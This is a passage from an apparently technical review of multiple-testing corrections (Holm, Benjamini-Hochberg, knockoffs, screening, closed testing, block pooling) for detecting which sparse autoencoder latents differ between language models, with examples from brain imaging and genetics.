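Correcting for every test can still leave many significant results. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, gave GPT-2 small 300 prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The model failed on 61 of them. They compared the failures with the successes on all 24,576 latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and 146 latents differed significantly under Holm's method. They preferred Holm to Benjamini-Hochberg because a person had to interpret every significant latent and would waste time on false positives.

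The top latent's automatic label was about cryptographic keys. GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone handed over "the keys" and on only 19 of the other 255. Without the keys prompts, the number of significant latents fell from 146 to five. Some of that drop reflects lower statistical power, since only 19 failures remained, but many of the 146 latents were probably responding to the word "keys".

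Removing the top latent's contribution did not help, and the model's correct answers on the 45 prompts fell from three to two. When the researchers repeated the analysis with five random sets of prompts, GPT-2 did badly on the keys prompts every time, but this latent ranked first only once. The correction had worked as intended, since the latent really was more active on failures, but many latents carried the same information, and chance largely decided which one ranked first. This weakens the idea that a single latent can be the whole finding.

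Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used a permutation test to compare models' answers to introspective questions with their answers to practical requests, such as recipes. They randomly reshuffled the answers between the two groups 200 times and each time recorded the largest difference in any latent. A latent's actual difference is significant at a family-wise error rate of 5% if it is larger than 95% of these maximums. Reshuffling the answers preserves the correlations between latents, so the test avoids the extra strictness of Bonferroni and Holm when latents are correlated.

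Comparing every latent with the largest difference across all latents in each shuffle also takes far less computation than comparing latents one by one with randomized networks. A few hundred shuffles are enough, however many latents there are.

The test has a weakness here because it shuffles individual answers as if they were independent, but they came from only 40 prompts, with 50 or 100 answers to each. A latent that responds to tomatoes could be significant just because one of the practical prompts asks for tomato soup. Shuffling whole prompts would be safer.

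### False discovery rates for related units

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate when tests are independent or have some kinds of positive dependence, but latents can be correlated in many ways. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (2026) proves that the true rate can exceed the target when the test statistics are correlated and normally distributed and the tests are two-sided. Many statisticians had expected the procedure to control the rate in this case, and comparisons of latents between two models are often of this kind. The proof does not establish how large the excess is for real latents.

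A stricter version of Benjamini-Hochberg, by Benjamini and Yekutieli, is valid under any dependence between tests, but it can remove most of the findings. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) studied how a network's activations for different classes of input relate to one another during training, testing 45 pairs of classes at each layer and stage. In one experiment, Benjamini-Hochberg gave 2,707 significant results. The stricter version kept 254, all from the first step of training, so a conclusion about later training depended entirely on Benjamini-Hochberg.

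The p-values were also too coarse to reveal an isolated difference. With the data split into eight parts, the smallest possible p-value was 2/256, or about 0.008. The stricter method could detect a difference only if at least 31 of the 45 pairs reached this minimum, and Benjamini-Hochberg only if at least eight did. If only one pair had truly differed, neither method could have found it without also reporting several false positives.

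A correction also has to cover everything the researchers tested. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), on models that make predictions from tables of data, applied Benjamini-Hochberg to its 30 headline results, which included a jump in probe accuracy between two layers and the effects of disabling parts of the models. All 30 passed. The paper calls the check "a weak sieve in practice" and prefers the Holm and Bonferroni corrections it had applied to smaller sets of tests. The check could not have removed any results, because the list contained only those that were already significant, and Benjamini-Hochberg at the 5% level keeps every result on a list if all the p-values are at or below 0.05.

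Researchers would make the equivalent mistake with latents if they shortlisted the 1,000 that changed most, tested those on the same data, and corrected for only 1,000 tests. They would have to correct for all 2.1 million latents or test the shortlist on new prompts.

### Knockoffs

Enkhbayar used model-X knockoffs, a method designed for correlated variables, to find latents related to sentiment. The method generates an artificial counterpart, or knockoff, for each latent. The knockoff should relate to the other latents exactly as the original does, so that swapping the two would leave the overall pattern of the data unchanged. The method generates knockoffs without using the sentiment labels, so they carry no information about sentiment beyond what the real latents carry.

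A classifier then predicts sentiment from all the latents and all the knockoffs together. Each latent receives the score

W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its knockoff|.

If a latent adds no information about sentiment, the classifier has no reason to prefer it to its knockoff, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many large positive scores are due to chance. The method selects every latent with a score of at least t, where t is the smallest value for which

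(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and q is the target false discovery rate.

Enkhbayar applied this to Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The SAE had 32,768 latents, but estimating their correlations requires more sentences than latents, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 with the highest average activation. With q = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158, which selected 129 latents. The formula implies that at most 11 latents scored −0.158 or lower.

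The first cut ignored the sentiment labels, so it did not bias the later test. But it removed 98% of the latents based on average activation, which is a poor criterion for a safety screen because the important latent may fire rarely. Even among the 512 that remained, the latent with the third-highest score fired on only 5% of the sentences. The paper concludes from such cases that simple filtering by activation is unwise, although it chose the 512 that way.

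The knockoffs may also be poor copies. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, while an SAE latent is typically zero on many inputs and positive on the rest. A normal variable is almost never exactly zero, so a latent and its knockoff can be easy to tell apart even if their correlations match. Enkhbayar says in the introduction that the method controls the false discovery rate without assuming normality, but acknowledges the normal approximation in the abstract. The true rate could therefore be above or below the 10% target. Running the method on invented labels with known answers would help measure the error.

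The paper then describes the other 75% of the 512 latents as noise or spurious correlations, which does not follow. Knockoffs test whether a latent adds information beyond the other latents. If two latents both track sentiment closely, the classifier may rely on one and ignore the other. A real but weak latent can also miss the threshold. The paper also reports, as evidence of a clean separation, that the selected latents' average score was 5.4 times the average size of the rejected latents' scores. But the method selected latents because their scores were high, so a large gap would appear even if many of the selected latents were false positives.

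A more basic problem is that the method can miss isolated effects. The numerator of the fraction is always at least 1, so with q = 0.1 the method selects either at least ten latents or none. If only one latent mattered, it would go unreported, however large its effect, unless at least nine others also passed. Holm's method has no such minimum. Knockoffs are therefore better suited to properties like sentiment, which many latents reflect, than to a search for a single dangerous latent.

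Enkhbayar acknowledges that the initial screening may miss rare but important latents. One suggestion for future work is to select groups of latents and then test the individual latents in those groups.

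## The case for testing blocks first and units second

Two-stage testing first tests blocks, then tests single units only inside the blocks that pass. It suits a researcher who expects broad effects but needs to know which units they involve. But an ordinary correction in the second stage does not account for the researcher having already used the same data to choose the blocks.

### Weak and strong control

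A procedure has weak control of the family-wise error rate if it keeps the rate at or below 5% when no unit differs. It has strong control if it does so no matter which units differ or how many.

Weak control is enough for deciding whether anything differs. It doesn't protect a claim about a particular unit when other units differ, because it limits false positives only when there are no real differences. Usually there are some. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so some latents almost certainly differ before and after it. In Noble and colleagues' comparison of tasks with rest, 87% of brain connections differed. A claim about one latent or one connection in such data needs strong control.

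The distinction between strong and weak control applies to each error rate separately. For independent tests, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure has strong control of the false discovery rate but only weak control of the family-wise error rate. The two rates are equal when no unit differs, because every finding is then false, but the family-wise error rate can be higher once some units differ.

### Following up inside a significant block

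Benjamini and Heller proposed a two-stage method in *False discovery rates for spatial signals* (2007). They first tested clusters of locations and controlled the false discovery rate over clusters, counting a cluster as a true finding if any location in it had a signal. They then tested the locations inside the significant clusters to remove those without a signal.

Once a block has passed, ordinary p-values for its units are misleading. If a block of ten units with no real differences passes a 5% test by chance, its values happened to be high, so its units have an average z-score of about 0.65 instead of zero. Benjamini and Heller therefore calculated each location's p-value conditional on its cluster having passed.

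In 2011, Meskaldji and colleagues studied a simpler version that uses ordinary p-values and a Bonferroni correction at both stages. If a block of b units is significant, the researcher tests each of its units with a cutoff of 0.05/b, instead of the 0.05/M needed when testing all M units individually.

They proved that, under a certain condition, a significant block must contain at least one significant unit. The reasoning is that the largest value in a block cannot be lower than the block's mean. If the mean has passed a threshold at least as high as the one for single units, the largest unit must pass too. With K blocks, this requires

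(1/√b) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.05/K) ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.05/b).

Realistic blocks rarely meet this condition, because averaging lowers the block threshold so much. Blocks of two units meet it if there are at least 18 blocks, but blocks of four meet it only if there are about 13,600 or more. In the 8 by 8 grid described earlier, a block of 12 units passes if its mean z-score is above 0.691, while a unit inside it needs a z-score of 2.64. A researcher can easily find a significant block that contains no significant unit.

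They also proved that, inside a significant block, the follow-up has more power than unit-wise testing because its cutoff is less strict. With 10,000 units in 100 blocks of 100, the z-score threshold drops from 4.42 to 3.29. If a unit truly differs by four standard errors and its block is sure to pass, the chance of detecting it rises from 34% to 76%. They note that two-stage testing is not necessarily more powerful overall, since unit-wise testing may find units in blocks that are not significant.

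The procedure has weak control. If nothing differs, there is at least a 95% chance that no block passes, in which case the researcher tests no units. But the paper's simulations showed that it lacks strong control. For example, suppose 20 of the 100 blocks have real differences in half their units and always pass. The other 1,000 units in those blocks are unaffected, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false positive. At least one false positive then occurs about 39% of the time. The five connections in the deletion-syndrome study came from a follow-up of this general kind, so they lack strong control too.

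A later method, from *Powerful Spatial Multiple Testing via Borrowing Neighboring Information* (2022), sets the cutoffs for the two stages together to account for the selection in the first stage. It gives each location two scores, one that draws on its neighbors and one based on the location alone, and requires both to be high enough. The method can set the neighborhood cutoff so low that every location passes, which reduces it to unit-wise testing.

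### Screening and filtering

Meskaldji, Vasung and colleagues (2015), in *Improved statistical evaluation of group differences in connectomes by screening–filtering strategy*, wanted strong control without Benjamini and Heller's conditional p-values, which take a long time to compute in large datasets and do not guarantee error control in small samples. Their method has five steps:

1. Test every unit and convert its p-value to a z-score.
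2. In each block of b units, add up the z-scores and divide the sum by √b. This is a standardized block mean, with a standard deviation of 1 if nothing in the block differs and the noise is independent.
3. Convert this number to a p-value for the block and compare it with a screening threshold. A lenient screen uses 0.05. A strict screen corrects for the number of blocks, for example by using 0.05/K.
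4. Divide the p-values of all units in the passing blocks by a relaxation coefficient r, which is greater than 1. Set every other unit's p-value to 1.
5. Apply Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg to the modified p-values, still counting all M units.

With Bonferroni in the last step, a unit in a passing block needs an original p-value of at most r × 0.05/M. The method makes the test easier for units in passing blocks, but it misses any real differences in the other blocks. A stricter screen lets fewer blocks through, so it allows a larger r.

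The coefficient should be as large as possible while keeping the expected number of false positives at or below 0.05. This would also give strong control of the family-wise error rate, because the probability of at least one false positive cannot exceed the expected number. The right value depends on how many units really differ and by how much, which is unknown, so the paper estimates it. It uses the average of the largest observed scores as the effect size, although a more cautious option was available.

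Simulations of the method used 200, 1,000 or 2,000 units in 20 or 50 blocks. Two to ten blocks had real differences, in an average of 25%, 50% or 75% of their units. With Bonferroni, the expected number of false positives was 0.035 for the strict screen, 0.044 for the lenient one and 0.046 for unit-wise testing. With Benjamini-Hochberg, the false discovery rate was between 0.053 and 0.057 for all three. The slight excess over the 0.05 target is probably simulation error, because unit-wise Benjamini-Hochberg had the highest rate and is proven to meet the target for independent tests like these.

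Screening almost always found more of the affected units than unit-wise testing did. When the differences were small, it sometimes had five or more times the power, but even that can be low. With 1,000 units and a true difference of one standard error, unit-wise Bonferroni detects an affected unit about 0.2% of the time, so five times that power is only about 1%. When the differences were large, all the methods did about equally well.

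The strict screen brought no gain with 200 units when only 25% of the units in affected blocks differed. A typical affected block had ten units, two or three of which differed. If these differ by two standard errors, the block passes the lenient screen about 47% of the time and the strict one about 11%. The authors recommend the strict screen only to researchers who are confident that their blocks match the real effects.

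### Children and adolescents

The authors then compared brain connections in 16 preschool children and 14 adolescents. They divided the brain's 83 regions into groups in six ways and formed blocks from the connections within and between groups. Two divisions were based on prior knowledge, such as the brain's lobes, and gave 91 blocks each. The other four came from algorithms that find densely connected groups of regions, and gave 10 to 45 blocks each.

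| Method | Error rate controlled for single connections | Significant connections |
|---|---|---|
| Every connection, Bonferroni | Family-wise error rate | 52 |
| Screening, then Bonferroni | Family-wise error rate | 81 to 102 |
| Every connection, Benjamini-Hochberg | False discovery rate | 432 |
| Screening, then Benjamini-Hochberg | False discovery rate | 737 to 875 |
| All connections in significant blocks | None | 1,329 to 3,458 |

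The ranges cover the six divisions and, for the two screening methods, both screens. Counting every connection in a significant block makes the total depend heavily on the division, because a significant block may contain only a few connections that differ. Screening blocks first and then testing connections gives much more stable totals. With Bonferroni, 69 connections were significant under every division and both screens. All 69 were stronger in the adolescents, which fits what other studies have found about how the brain matures.

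Screening appears to have nearly doubled the number of findings, but part of the increase may come from a looser standard. When an algorithm divided the brain into ten blocks, nine passed the strict screen. They contained 3,458 of the 3,486 possible connections, so the screen removed almost none. The method still divided the p-values by 7.01 before the Bonferroni correction. Assuming those nine blocks would pass in any repeat of the study, the expected number of false positives stays at or below 0.05 only if at least about 86% of all connections truly differ. If half of them do, it is about 0.18.

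The Benjamini-Hochberg version, which found 875 connections, has the same problem. Its coefficient for this division was 5.16, which makes the procedure almost identical to testing every connection with a false discovery target of 26% instead of 5%.

The simulations would not have revealed this, since at most a fifth of the simulated blocks had real differences. In the comparison of children and adolescents, between a third and nine tenths of the blocks passed the strict screen. The claim of strong control is therefore doubtful when effects are widespread. Correlated noise could also weaken control, because the calculation of r assumes independent noise in unaffected blocks. In a block of 38 units, a correlation of 0.1 between every pair raises the chance of passing the lenient screen by luck from 5% to 22%. With Bonferroni, at least, dividing p-values by r cannot raise the expected number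 of false positives above 0.05 × r.

Screening can also lose an isolated effect, and no choice of r removes this risk. A unit in a block that fails the screen gets a p-value of 1, so the method can never report it, however strong the original evidence. In the 8 by 8 grid, the value of 9.18 is in a block that fails the strict screen and only just passes the lenient one, with a block p-value of about 0.045. If its neighbors had been slightly lower, both screens would have discarded it.

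### What a significant cluster means

Cluster inference, the most common approach in fMRI, also looks for groups before single voxels, but the data determine the boundaries of the groups. The researcher picks a z-score threshold, finds every connected cluster of voxels above it, and keeps the clusters that are larger than chance would normally produce. The minimum size depends on the threshold. Weeda's *The joys of doing a lot of t-tests* gives the example of a study of how people respond to voices and other sounds, where the minimum is 597 voxels for a threshold of 2.3 and 25 voxels for a threshold of 4.

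The results can depend strongly on the initial threshold. The network-based statistic applies the same idea to brain connections. When Meskaldji and colleagues used it to compare the children and adolescents, the component it detected shrank from 1,051 connections to none as they raised the threshold.

The null hypothesis for a cluster is that none of its voxels is active, so a significant result shows only that at least one is. The larger the cluster, the less precisely a significant result locates the activity, which researchers call the spatial specificity paradox.

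*Cluster extent inference revisited* (Goeman, Górecki and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with scans of 80 people doing a memory task. Six clusters were significant. One had 7,956 voxels, most but not all of them in the cerebellum. The only active voxel could be outside the cerebellum, so this cluster doesn't show that the cerebellum was active. The smallest cluster does show this, because all 100 of its voxels were in the cerebellum. A reader of the original analysis would probably have paid more attention to the large cluster.

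Testing the voxels inside a significant cluster with ordinary p-values would not solve this, for the reasons given above. It would be even less reliable than testing the units inside a fixed block, because the data also determined the cluster's boundaries.

### A closed test of four units

Goeman and Solari (2012), in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, used closed testing, a method from 1976, to reverse the usual procedure. Normally the researcher chooses an error rate and the method selects the findings. In their approach, the researcher selects any set of units and the method gives an upper limit on how many of them are false positives. Subtracting that limit from the size of the set gives a lower limit on the number of real differences.

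Weeda explains closed testing with an imaginary brain of four voxels, A, B, C and D, with p-values of 0.026, 0.029, 0.031 and 0.207. The procedure, which *On the error control of invariant causal prediction* (2024) summarizes in three steps, begins by testing every possible set of voxels. The null hypothesis for a set is that none of its voxels is active.

Weeda uses the Simes test for this, which rejects a set exactly when the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, applied to that set alone, would reject at least one hypothesis in it. For A and B, the cutoffs are 0.025 and 0.05. The smaller p-value, 0.026, is just above its cutoff, but the larger, 0.029, is below 0.05, so the test rejects the pair. For A and D, neither p-value meets its cutoff.

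In the next step, closed testing rejects a set only if the Simes test rejects that set and every larger set that contains it.

| Sets | Simes test rejects | Closed testing rejects |
|---|---|---|
| ABCD | Yes | Yes |
| ABC, ABD, ACD, BCD | Yes | Yes |
| AB, AC, BC | Yes | Yes |
| AD, BD, CD | No | No |
| A, B, C | Yes | No |
| D | No | No |

Voxel A passes by itself, since 0.026 is below 0.05, but closed testing does not reject it because the Simes test did not reject AD. The same happens to B and C.

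The last step turns these results into a count. Suppose the researcher chooses A, B and C. If only one were active, the other two would be an inactive pair, but closed testing has rejected that possibility for all three pairs. So at least two of the three are active, but the method cannot identify which two. For A, B and D, the lower bound is one, because A and D could both be inactive. In general, the lower bound is the size of the chosen set minus the size of its largest subset that closed testing did not reject.

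Bonferroni would select nothing here, because no p-value is below 0.0125. Benjamini-Hochberg would select A, B and C, but it limits only the expected share of false positives. If A, B and C formed a significant cluster, cluster inference would show that at least one of them is active, while closed testing shows that at least two are.

All these bounds hold simultaneously with a probability of at least 95%. The Simes test has at most a 5% chance of rejecting the set of all truly inactive voxels. If it does not reject that set, closed testing cannot reject any smaller set of inactive voxels, because it would have to reject the full set too. Every set that closed testing rejects then contains an active voxel, so every lower bound is correct. Because the guarantee covers all sets, the researcher can choose one after seeing the data. *Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in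 Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2016) points out that the researcher can also revise the choice any number of times.

### Choosing regions after seeing the data

Rosenblatt, Finos and colleagues applied this method to whole brains in *All-Resolutions Inference for Brain Imaging*. All-resolutions inference gives a lower bound on the share of truly active voxels in any region, including anatomical blocks, data-driven clusters and single voxels. The researcher still has to choose the error rate and how to calculate p-values in advance. Four voxels form only 15 sets and a whole brain forms astronomically many, but a mathematical shortcut gives the bounds in seconds.

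In one of the paper's datasets, 34 people pressed a button for some faces and held back for others. In a cluster of 1,835 voxels at the front of the right hemisphere, the lower bound on the share of active voxels was 46%. Raising the z-score threshold from 3.2 to 4 left 963 of those voxels and increased the bound to 86%. With cluster inference, searching within a cluster like this would invalidate the error control.

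A test of the method on brain responses to voices used 33 people to calculate the lower bounds and 66 others to see how many voxels in each region responded again. No bound was higher than the share that responded in the second group. For the two largest clusters, the bounds were 75% and 74%, and the shares were 91% and 98%. For smaller clusters, the bounds were often far below the shares. One cluster of 249 voxels had a bound of 6%, but 98% of its voxels responded in the second group.

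Goeman and colleagues later derived similar bounds from cluster inference itself, so that every significant cluster has a bound above zero. In the memory task, the four largest clusters had bounds between 33% and 40%. These figures come from an approximate algorithm that can slightly overstate the bounds. The version with a formal guarantee gives 20% to 31%. They also analyzed 818 datasets from a public database and found that, at the usual threshold, most of the significant regions had bounds below 20% to 30%. A higher threshold gives smaller regions with higher bounds, so researchers have to balance detecting activity against locating it precisely.

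All-resolutions inference handles isolated effects much better than screening does. Any unit that passes a Bonferroni correction also passes under this method, regardless of its neighbors, and every region that contains it has a bound above zero. The 9.18 in the grid would still be detected. For single units, the method is only slightly more sensitive than Bonferroni. Most of its advantage is in larger regions, where it can show that many units differ without identifying them. A researcher who only wants to know whether a cluster contains any activity, at a threshold chosen in advance, may get more power from ordinary cluster inference.

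*Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2012) praised the approach but warned that its statistical power is good for a few dozen hypotheses and deteriorates as the number reaches the hundreds. The high bounds for large clusters show that the method can work with far more tests when the signal is strong and widespread, but the low bounds for small clusters suggest that the concern was partly right.

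The Simes test also requires an assumption about how the tests depend on one another, similar to the one behind Benjamini-Hochberg. Rosenblatt and colleagues cite earlier work that supports this assumption for brain maps, but that work does not cover latents. Anyone comparing two models with this method should therefore check the assumption first, for example on simulated data with correlations similar to those among the latents.

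A region with a bound of zero can still contain many active voxels. Rosenblatt and colleagues sometimes describe such regions as containing none, but in their own check, two clusters had bounds of zero even though 46% and 61% of their voxels responded in the second group. The method also cannot give useful upper bounds, because no finite amount of data can rule out a very small difference. A safety team could use it to show that at least 30% of the latents in some group had changed after training, but not to show that a group had stayed the same.

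## When averaging hides an isolated effect

Whether a block mean hides an effect depends mainly on how many units it affects. If the noise is normally distributed and independent across units, the chance of detecting the effect is easy to calculate.

Take a block of b units. Suppose k of them shift by d standard errors and the rest do not change. The standardized block mean, which is the sum of the block's z-scores divided by √b, has the same amount of noise as a single z-score. It shifts by

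kd / √b.

An affected unit shifts by d when tested alone, so pooling multiplies the shift by k/√b, which can be far above or far below 1.

The rest of this section uses an invented example. Researchers have divided a sparse autoencoder's 32,768 latents in advance into 256 blocks of 128. They compare two models, look only for increases, and use a Bonferroni correction at a family-wise error rate of 5%. A single latent is significant if its z-score is above 4.67, and a block is significant if its standardized mean is above 3.55.

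Suppose that one latent rises by six standard errors and nothing else changes, as might happen if training strengthened a single "persona" latent. Unit-wise testing detects the rise about 91% of the time. The block mean shifts by only 6/√128, or 0.53, of its own standard errors and passes its threshold about 0.1% of the time.

Suppose instead that 30 latents in one block rise by two standard errors each. Unit-wise testing detects each one 0.4% of the time and at least one 11% of the time. The standardized block mean shifts by 60/√128, or 5.3, and exceeds its significance threshold 96% of the time.

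More data barely helps the block mean detect the lone shifted latent. Four times as many prompts would double the shift to 12 standard errors, but the block mean would still detect it less than 1% of the time. A 50% chance of detection would require a shift of about 40 standard errors, which would take about 45 times as many prompts.

Using smaller blocks helps more, but not enough. In 2010, Meskaldji and colleagues suggested shrinking blocks that have few affected units, if necessary to two units each. The lone latent's block passes about 2% of the time with blocks of eight and 39% with blocks of two. Even the higher rate is less than half the detection rate of unit-wise testing.

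### The square-root rule

If k is at least √b, the block mean shifts by at least as much as a single affected unit does. The block test also has a lower threshold, because there are fewer blocks than units. It therefore always has more power than the test of any given affected unit. Meskaldji and colleagues derived this rule in 2011. For blocks of 128, √b is 11.3, so 12 affected latents are always enough.

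The rule is sufficient but not necessary, because it ignores how much lower the block threshold is. Write t₁ for the unit threshold and t₂ for the block threshold. The block test has more power when

kd/√b − t₂ > d − t₁,

which rearranges to

k > √b × (1 − (t₁ − t₂)/d).

In the example, t₁ − t₂ is 1.12. If each affected latent shifts by two standard errors, the break-even is just under five latents instead of 12. For larger shifts, the subtracted term shrinks and the break-even rises toward √b. This is why Meskaldji and colleagues found that pooling helps most when effects and samples are both small.

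A test can pass the break-even point and still have too little power to be useful. With five latents shifted by two standard errors, both tests have about 0.4% power. The block mean needs 21 such latents for a 50% chance of detection and 25 for an 80% chance.

The comparison also favors pooling, because it measures the block mean against a test of one particular latent. A safety team would usually be satisfied to find any of the affected latents, and if k are affected, it has k chances to find one. The table shows how many latents in a block of 128 must be affected before the block mean does better, under each comparison.

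| Shift in each affected latent, in standard errors | Latents needed to beat the chance of finding a given one | Latents needed to beat the chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 14 |
| 4 | 9 | 17 |

The square-root rule can fail when the aim is to detect any effect at all. With 12 latents shifted by four standard errors, unit-wise testing finds at least one of them 97% of the time, while the block mean passes 76% of the time. Unit-wise testing also identifies specific latents.

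These figures assume that the affected latents are all in the same block. If a boundary splits the 30 latents evenly between two blocks, the chance that at least one block passes falls from 96% to 34%. If the latents are scattered over 30 blocks, the chance falls to about 1%, well below the 11% for unit-wise testing.

### Increases and decreases

Increases and decreases cancel when signed changes are averaged. If 25 of the 30 latents rise by two standard errors and five fall by the same amount, the power of the block mean test drops from 96% to 50%. If 15 rise and 15 fall, the expected mean shift is zero, and the block passes only as often as it would by chance. A two-sided test does not solve this, because it detects a large mean in either direction and the expected mean shift is still zero.

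In Noble and colleagues' brain data, roughly 30% of the connections in flagged networks moved in the opposite direction from the network as a whole. With the same split among the 30 latents, 21 would rise and nine would fall, and a test of the block mean would detect the change about 8% of the time.

Unit-wise testing loses much less. A one-sided test for increases can still find the latents that rose, and a two-sided test finds changes in either direction but requires a slightly higher threshold.

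### Correlated signals and correlated noise

Correlation between units helps pooling if it comes from a real effect, because k is then larger, and hurts if it comes from noise. Neuroscientists call these signal correlation and noise correlation. Smith and Parker (2021), in *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information*, measured both while monkeys judged the depth of visual patterns. Signal correlation was how similarly two neurons responded across different depths, and noise correlation was how similarly their responses fluctuated when the same depth was shown repeatedly.

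How much noise correlation hurts depends on its average, ρ, over all pairs of units in the block. It multiplies the variance of the block mean by

1 + (b − 1)ρ.

For 128 latents and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 13.7, so the standard deviation is 3.7 times as large. The shift caused by 30 affected latents falls from 5.3 standard errors to 1.4, and power falls from 96% to about 2%. The square-root rule also changes, so that 42 of the 128 latents must be affected, instead of 12, for pooling to be certain to beat the test of a given latent.

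Larger blocks would not restore the lost power. If the same share of latents is affected, each by two standard errors, the shift in the block mean cannot exceed about 1.5 standard errors, however many latents the block contains. The power of unit-wise testing barely changes, because the lone latent's noise is the same and the Bonferroni correction is valid under any correlation. The test still detects that latent 91% of the time.

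A correlation of 0.1 is easy to overlook, and a researcher who assumes independent noise will get false positives instead of low power. In the example, each unaffected block would have a 17% chance of passing instead of 0.02%, so about 43 of the 256 blocks would pass even if nothing had changed.

Geneticists have met this problem when testing whether a set of related genes is more active in one group of samples than another. Wu and Smyth (2012), in *Camera*, simulated sets of 100 genes with no real differences and a correlation of only 0.05 between genes. Four existing methods gave false positives 24% to 28% of the time, when the rate should have been 1%. The variance formula predicts a rate of about 29%.

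The CAMERA method estimates the average correlation between genes in a gene set and widens the standard error accordingly. It first subtracts the differences between the experimental groups, so that real effects don't enter the estimate, and then measures how the genes vary together in what remains. This lowered the false positive rate to 0.9%. Researchers comparing two models could similarly subtract each latent's average difference between the models, then measure how the remaining differences vary together across prompts. The correction controls false positives, but it does not recover the power lost to correlated noise.

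Units that share signals often share noise too. In Smith and Parker's recordings, the fast fluctuations of two neurons within the same brain area were more strongly correlated when the neurons preferred similar depths. Such noise is especially harmful because it resembles the response to a real change in the stimulus. Latents could have a similar problem. If a block consists of latents that respond to legal language, a few extra contracts among the prompts could raise all their activations together. Giving both models the same prompts removes part of this noise, but only to the extent that both respond to the contracts in the same way.

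### Other ways to summarize a block

In 2010, Meskaldji and colleagues recommended replacing the mean with another summary when few units in a block are affected. Each alternative below reduces the block to one number and then corrects for testing 256 blocks.

Testing the block maximum, which is the largest z-score in a block, requires the same threshold as testing each latent separately. It involves only 256 tests and does not dilute a lone effect, but the largest of 128 noisy values is usually high even when nothing has changed. To keep the false positive rate for each block at 0.05/256, the threshold has to be 4.67.

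The median, which was unaffected by the planted outliers in the 8 by 8 grid, almost never detects the lone latent. It detects the 30 latents only about 40% of the time, because they make up less than a quarter of the block and the median mostly reflects the rest.

Increases and decreases both raise the sum of squared z-scores. With no real differences, the sum averages 128, and the block passes if the sum exceeds about 193. Thirty latents shifted by two standard errors each raise the average to 248. A single latent shifted by six standard errors raises it only to 164, so the block passes about 8% of the time.

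Fisher's combination, which Neumann and colleagues used to pool evidence across people, can also pool the units of a block:

F = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_b).

The lone latent's very small p-value typically adds about 42 to its block's total, compared with 2 for an unaffected latent. But the total for an unaffected block varies by about 23 in either direction, and with 256 blocks the threshold is about 88 above the average, so the lone latent's block exceeds it about 4% of the time.

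The Simes test, which closed testing used in the previous section, can reject a null hypothesis when several p-values are moderately small but none is small enough alone. That combination hardly ever occurs in the example, so the test gives almost the same results as the maximum.

The table shows the percent chance that the affected block passes. It also includes a case in which all 128 latents rise by half a standard error. The p-values for the maximum, Simes and Fisher are one-sided.

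| Summary | One latent up by 6 | 30 up by 2 | 15 up by 2, 15 down by 2 | All 128 up by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum or Simes | 91 | 11 | 6 | 0.2 |
| Mean | 0.1 | 96 | Under 0.1 | 98 |
| Sum of squares | 8 | 98 | 98 | 5 |
| Fisher | 4 | Over 99 | 25 | 95 |

The mean is the best of these only when a small change affects every latent in the block. With 30 affected latents, the sum of squares and Fisher's combination both do slightly better, even though all the changes are in the same direction. These figures again assume independent noise. Correlated noise makes the sum of squares and Fisher's combination more variable too, so their thresholds would have to be higher.

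Simulations in genetics show a similar pattern. To find out whether a gene affects a disease, researchers often pool its rare variants, since each is too uncommon to test alone. A burden test adds the variants together, like a block mean. Another test, SKAT, uses a weighted sum of squares. *RAREsim2* (Murphy, Barnard and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on simulated groups of 5,000 patients and 5,000 healthy people.

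SKAT was far more powerful than the burden test when some variants raised the risk and others lowered it. When all the relevant variants raised the risk, the burden test was more powerful only if more than about 20% of the variants were relevant. Below that, the irrelevant variants diluted the combined effect. Murphy and colleagues point out that a better result from SKAT therefore does not show that a gene contains protective variants. By the same reasoning, if a sum of squares detects a change in a block of latents and the mean does not, the latents may have changed in opposite directions, or only a few of them may have changed.

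### Sparse and dense effects

Statisticians have worked out which of these tests is best as the number of units becomes very large. They call effects dense when many units are affected and sparse when few are. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) places the boundary at the square root of the number of units. This matches the pooling rule for much the same reason: the noise in a sum over b units grows with √b.

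For dense effects in either direction, there is a proof that no test does substantially better than the sum of squares. For very sparse effects, which change no more than about the fourth root of the number of units, the maximum is the best choice. In a block of 128 latents, the fourth root is 3.4 and the square root is 11.3, so as a rough guide, the maximum suits up to three affected latents and the sum of squares suits 12 or more.

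The gap between the two tests widens as the number of units grows. The sum of squares needs a shift on the order of p^(1/4) standard errors to detect a single effect among p units, while the maximum needs about √(2 ln p). For all 32,768 latents taken as one block, these thresholds are about 13.5 and 4.6 standard errors.

When the number of real effects is between the fourth root and the square root of the number of comparisons, neither the sum nor the maximum is the best available test. The effects are too few to move the sum noticeably and too weak to stand out from the largest noise values. A method called higher criticism can still detect them. The idea comes from a story the statistician John Tukey told his students in 1976, about a young psychologist who was proud of 11 significant results from 250 tests, when chance alone would produce 12.5 on average at the 5% level.

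Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results is itself surprisingly high. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, extended this from the 5% cutoff to a whole range of cutoffs. If p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest of b p-values, the statistic is the largest value of

√b × (i/b − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)).

The fraction i/b is the share of p-values at or below p₍ᵢ₎, and p₍ᵢ₎ is the share expected by chance. The denominator expresses the excess in standard deviations.

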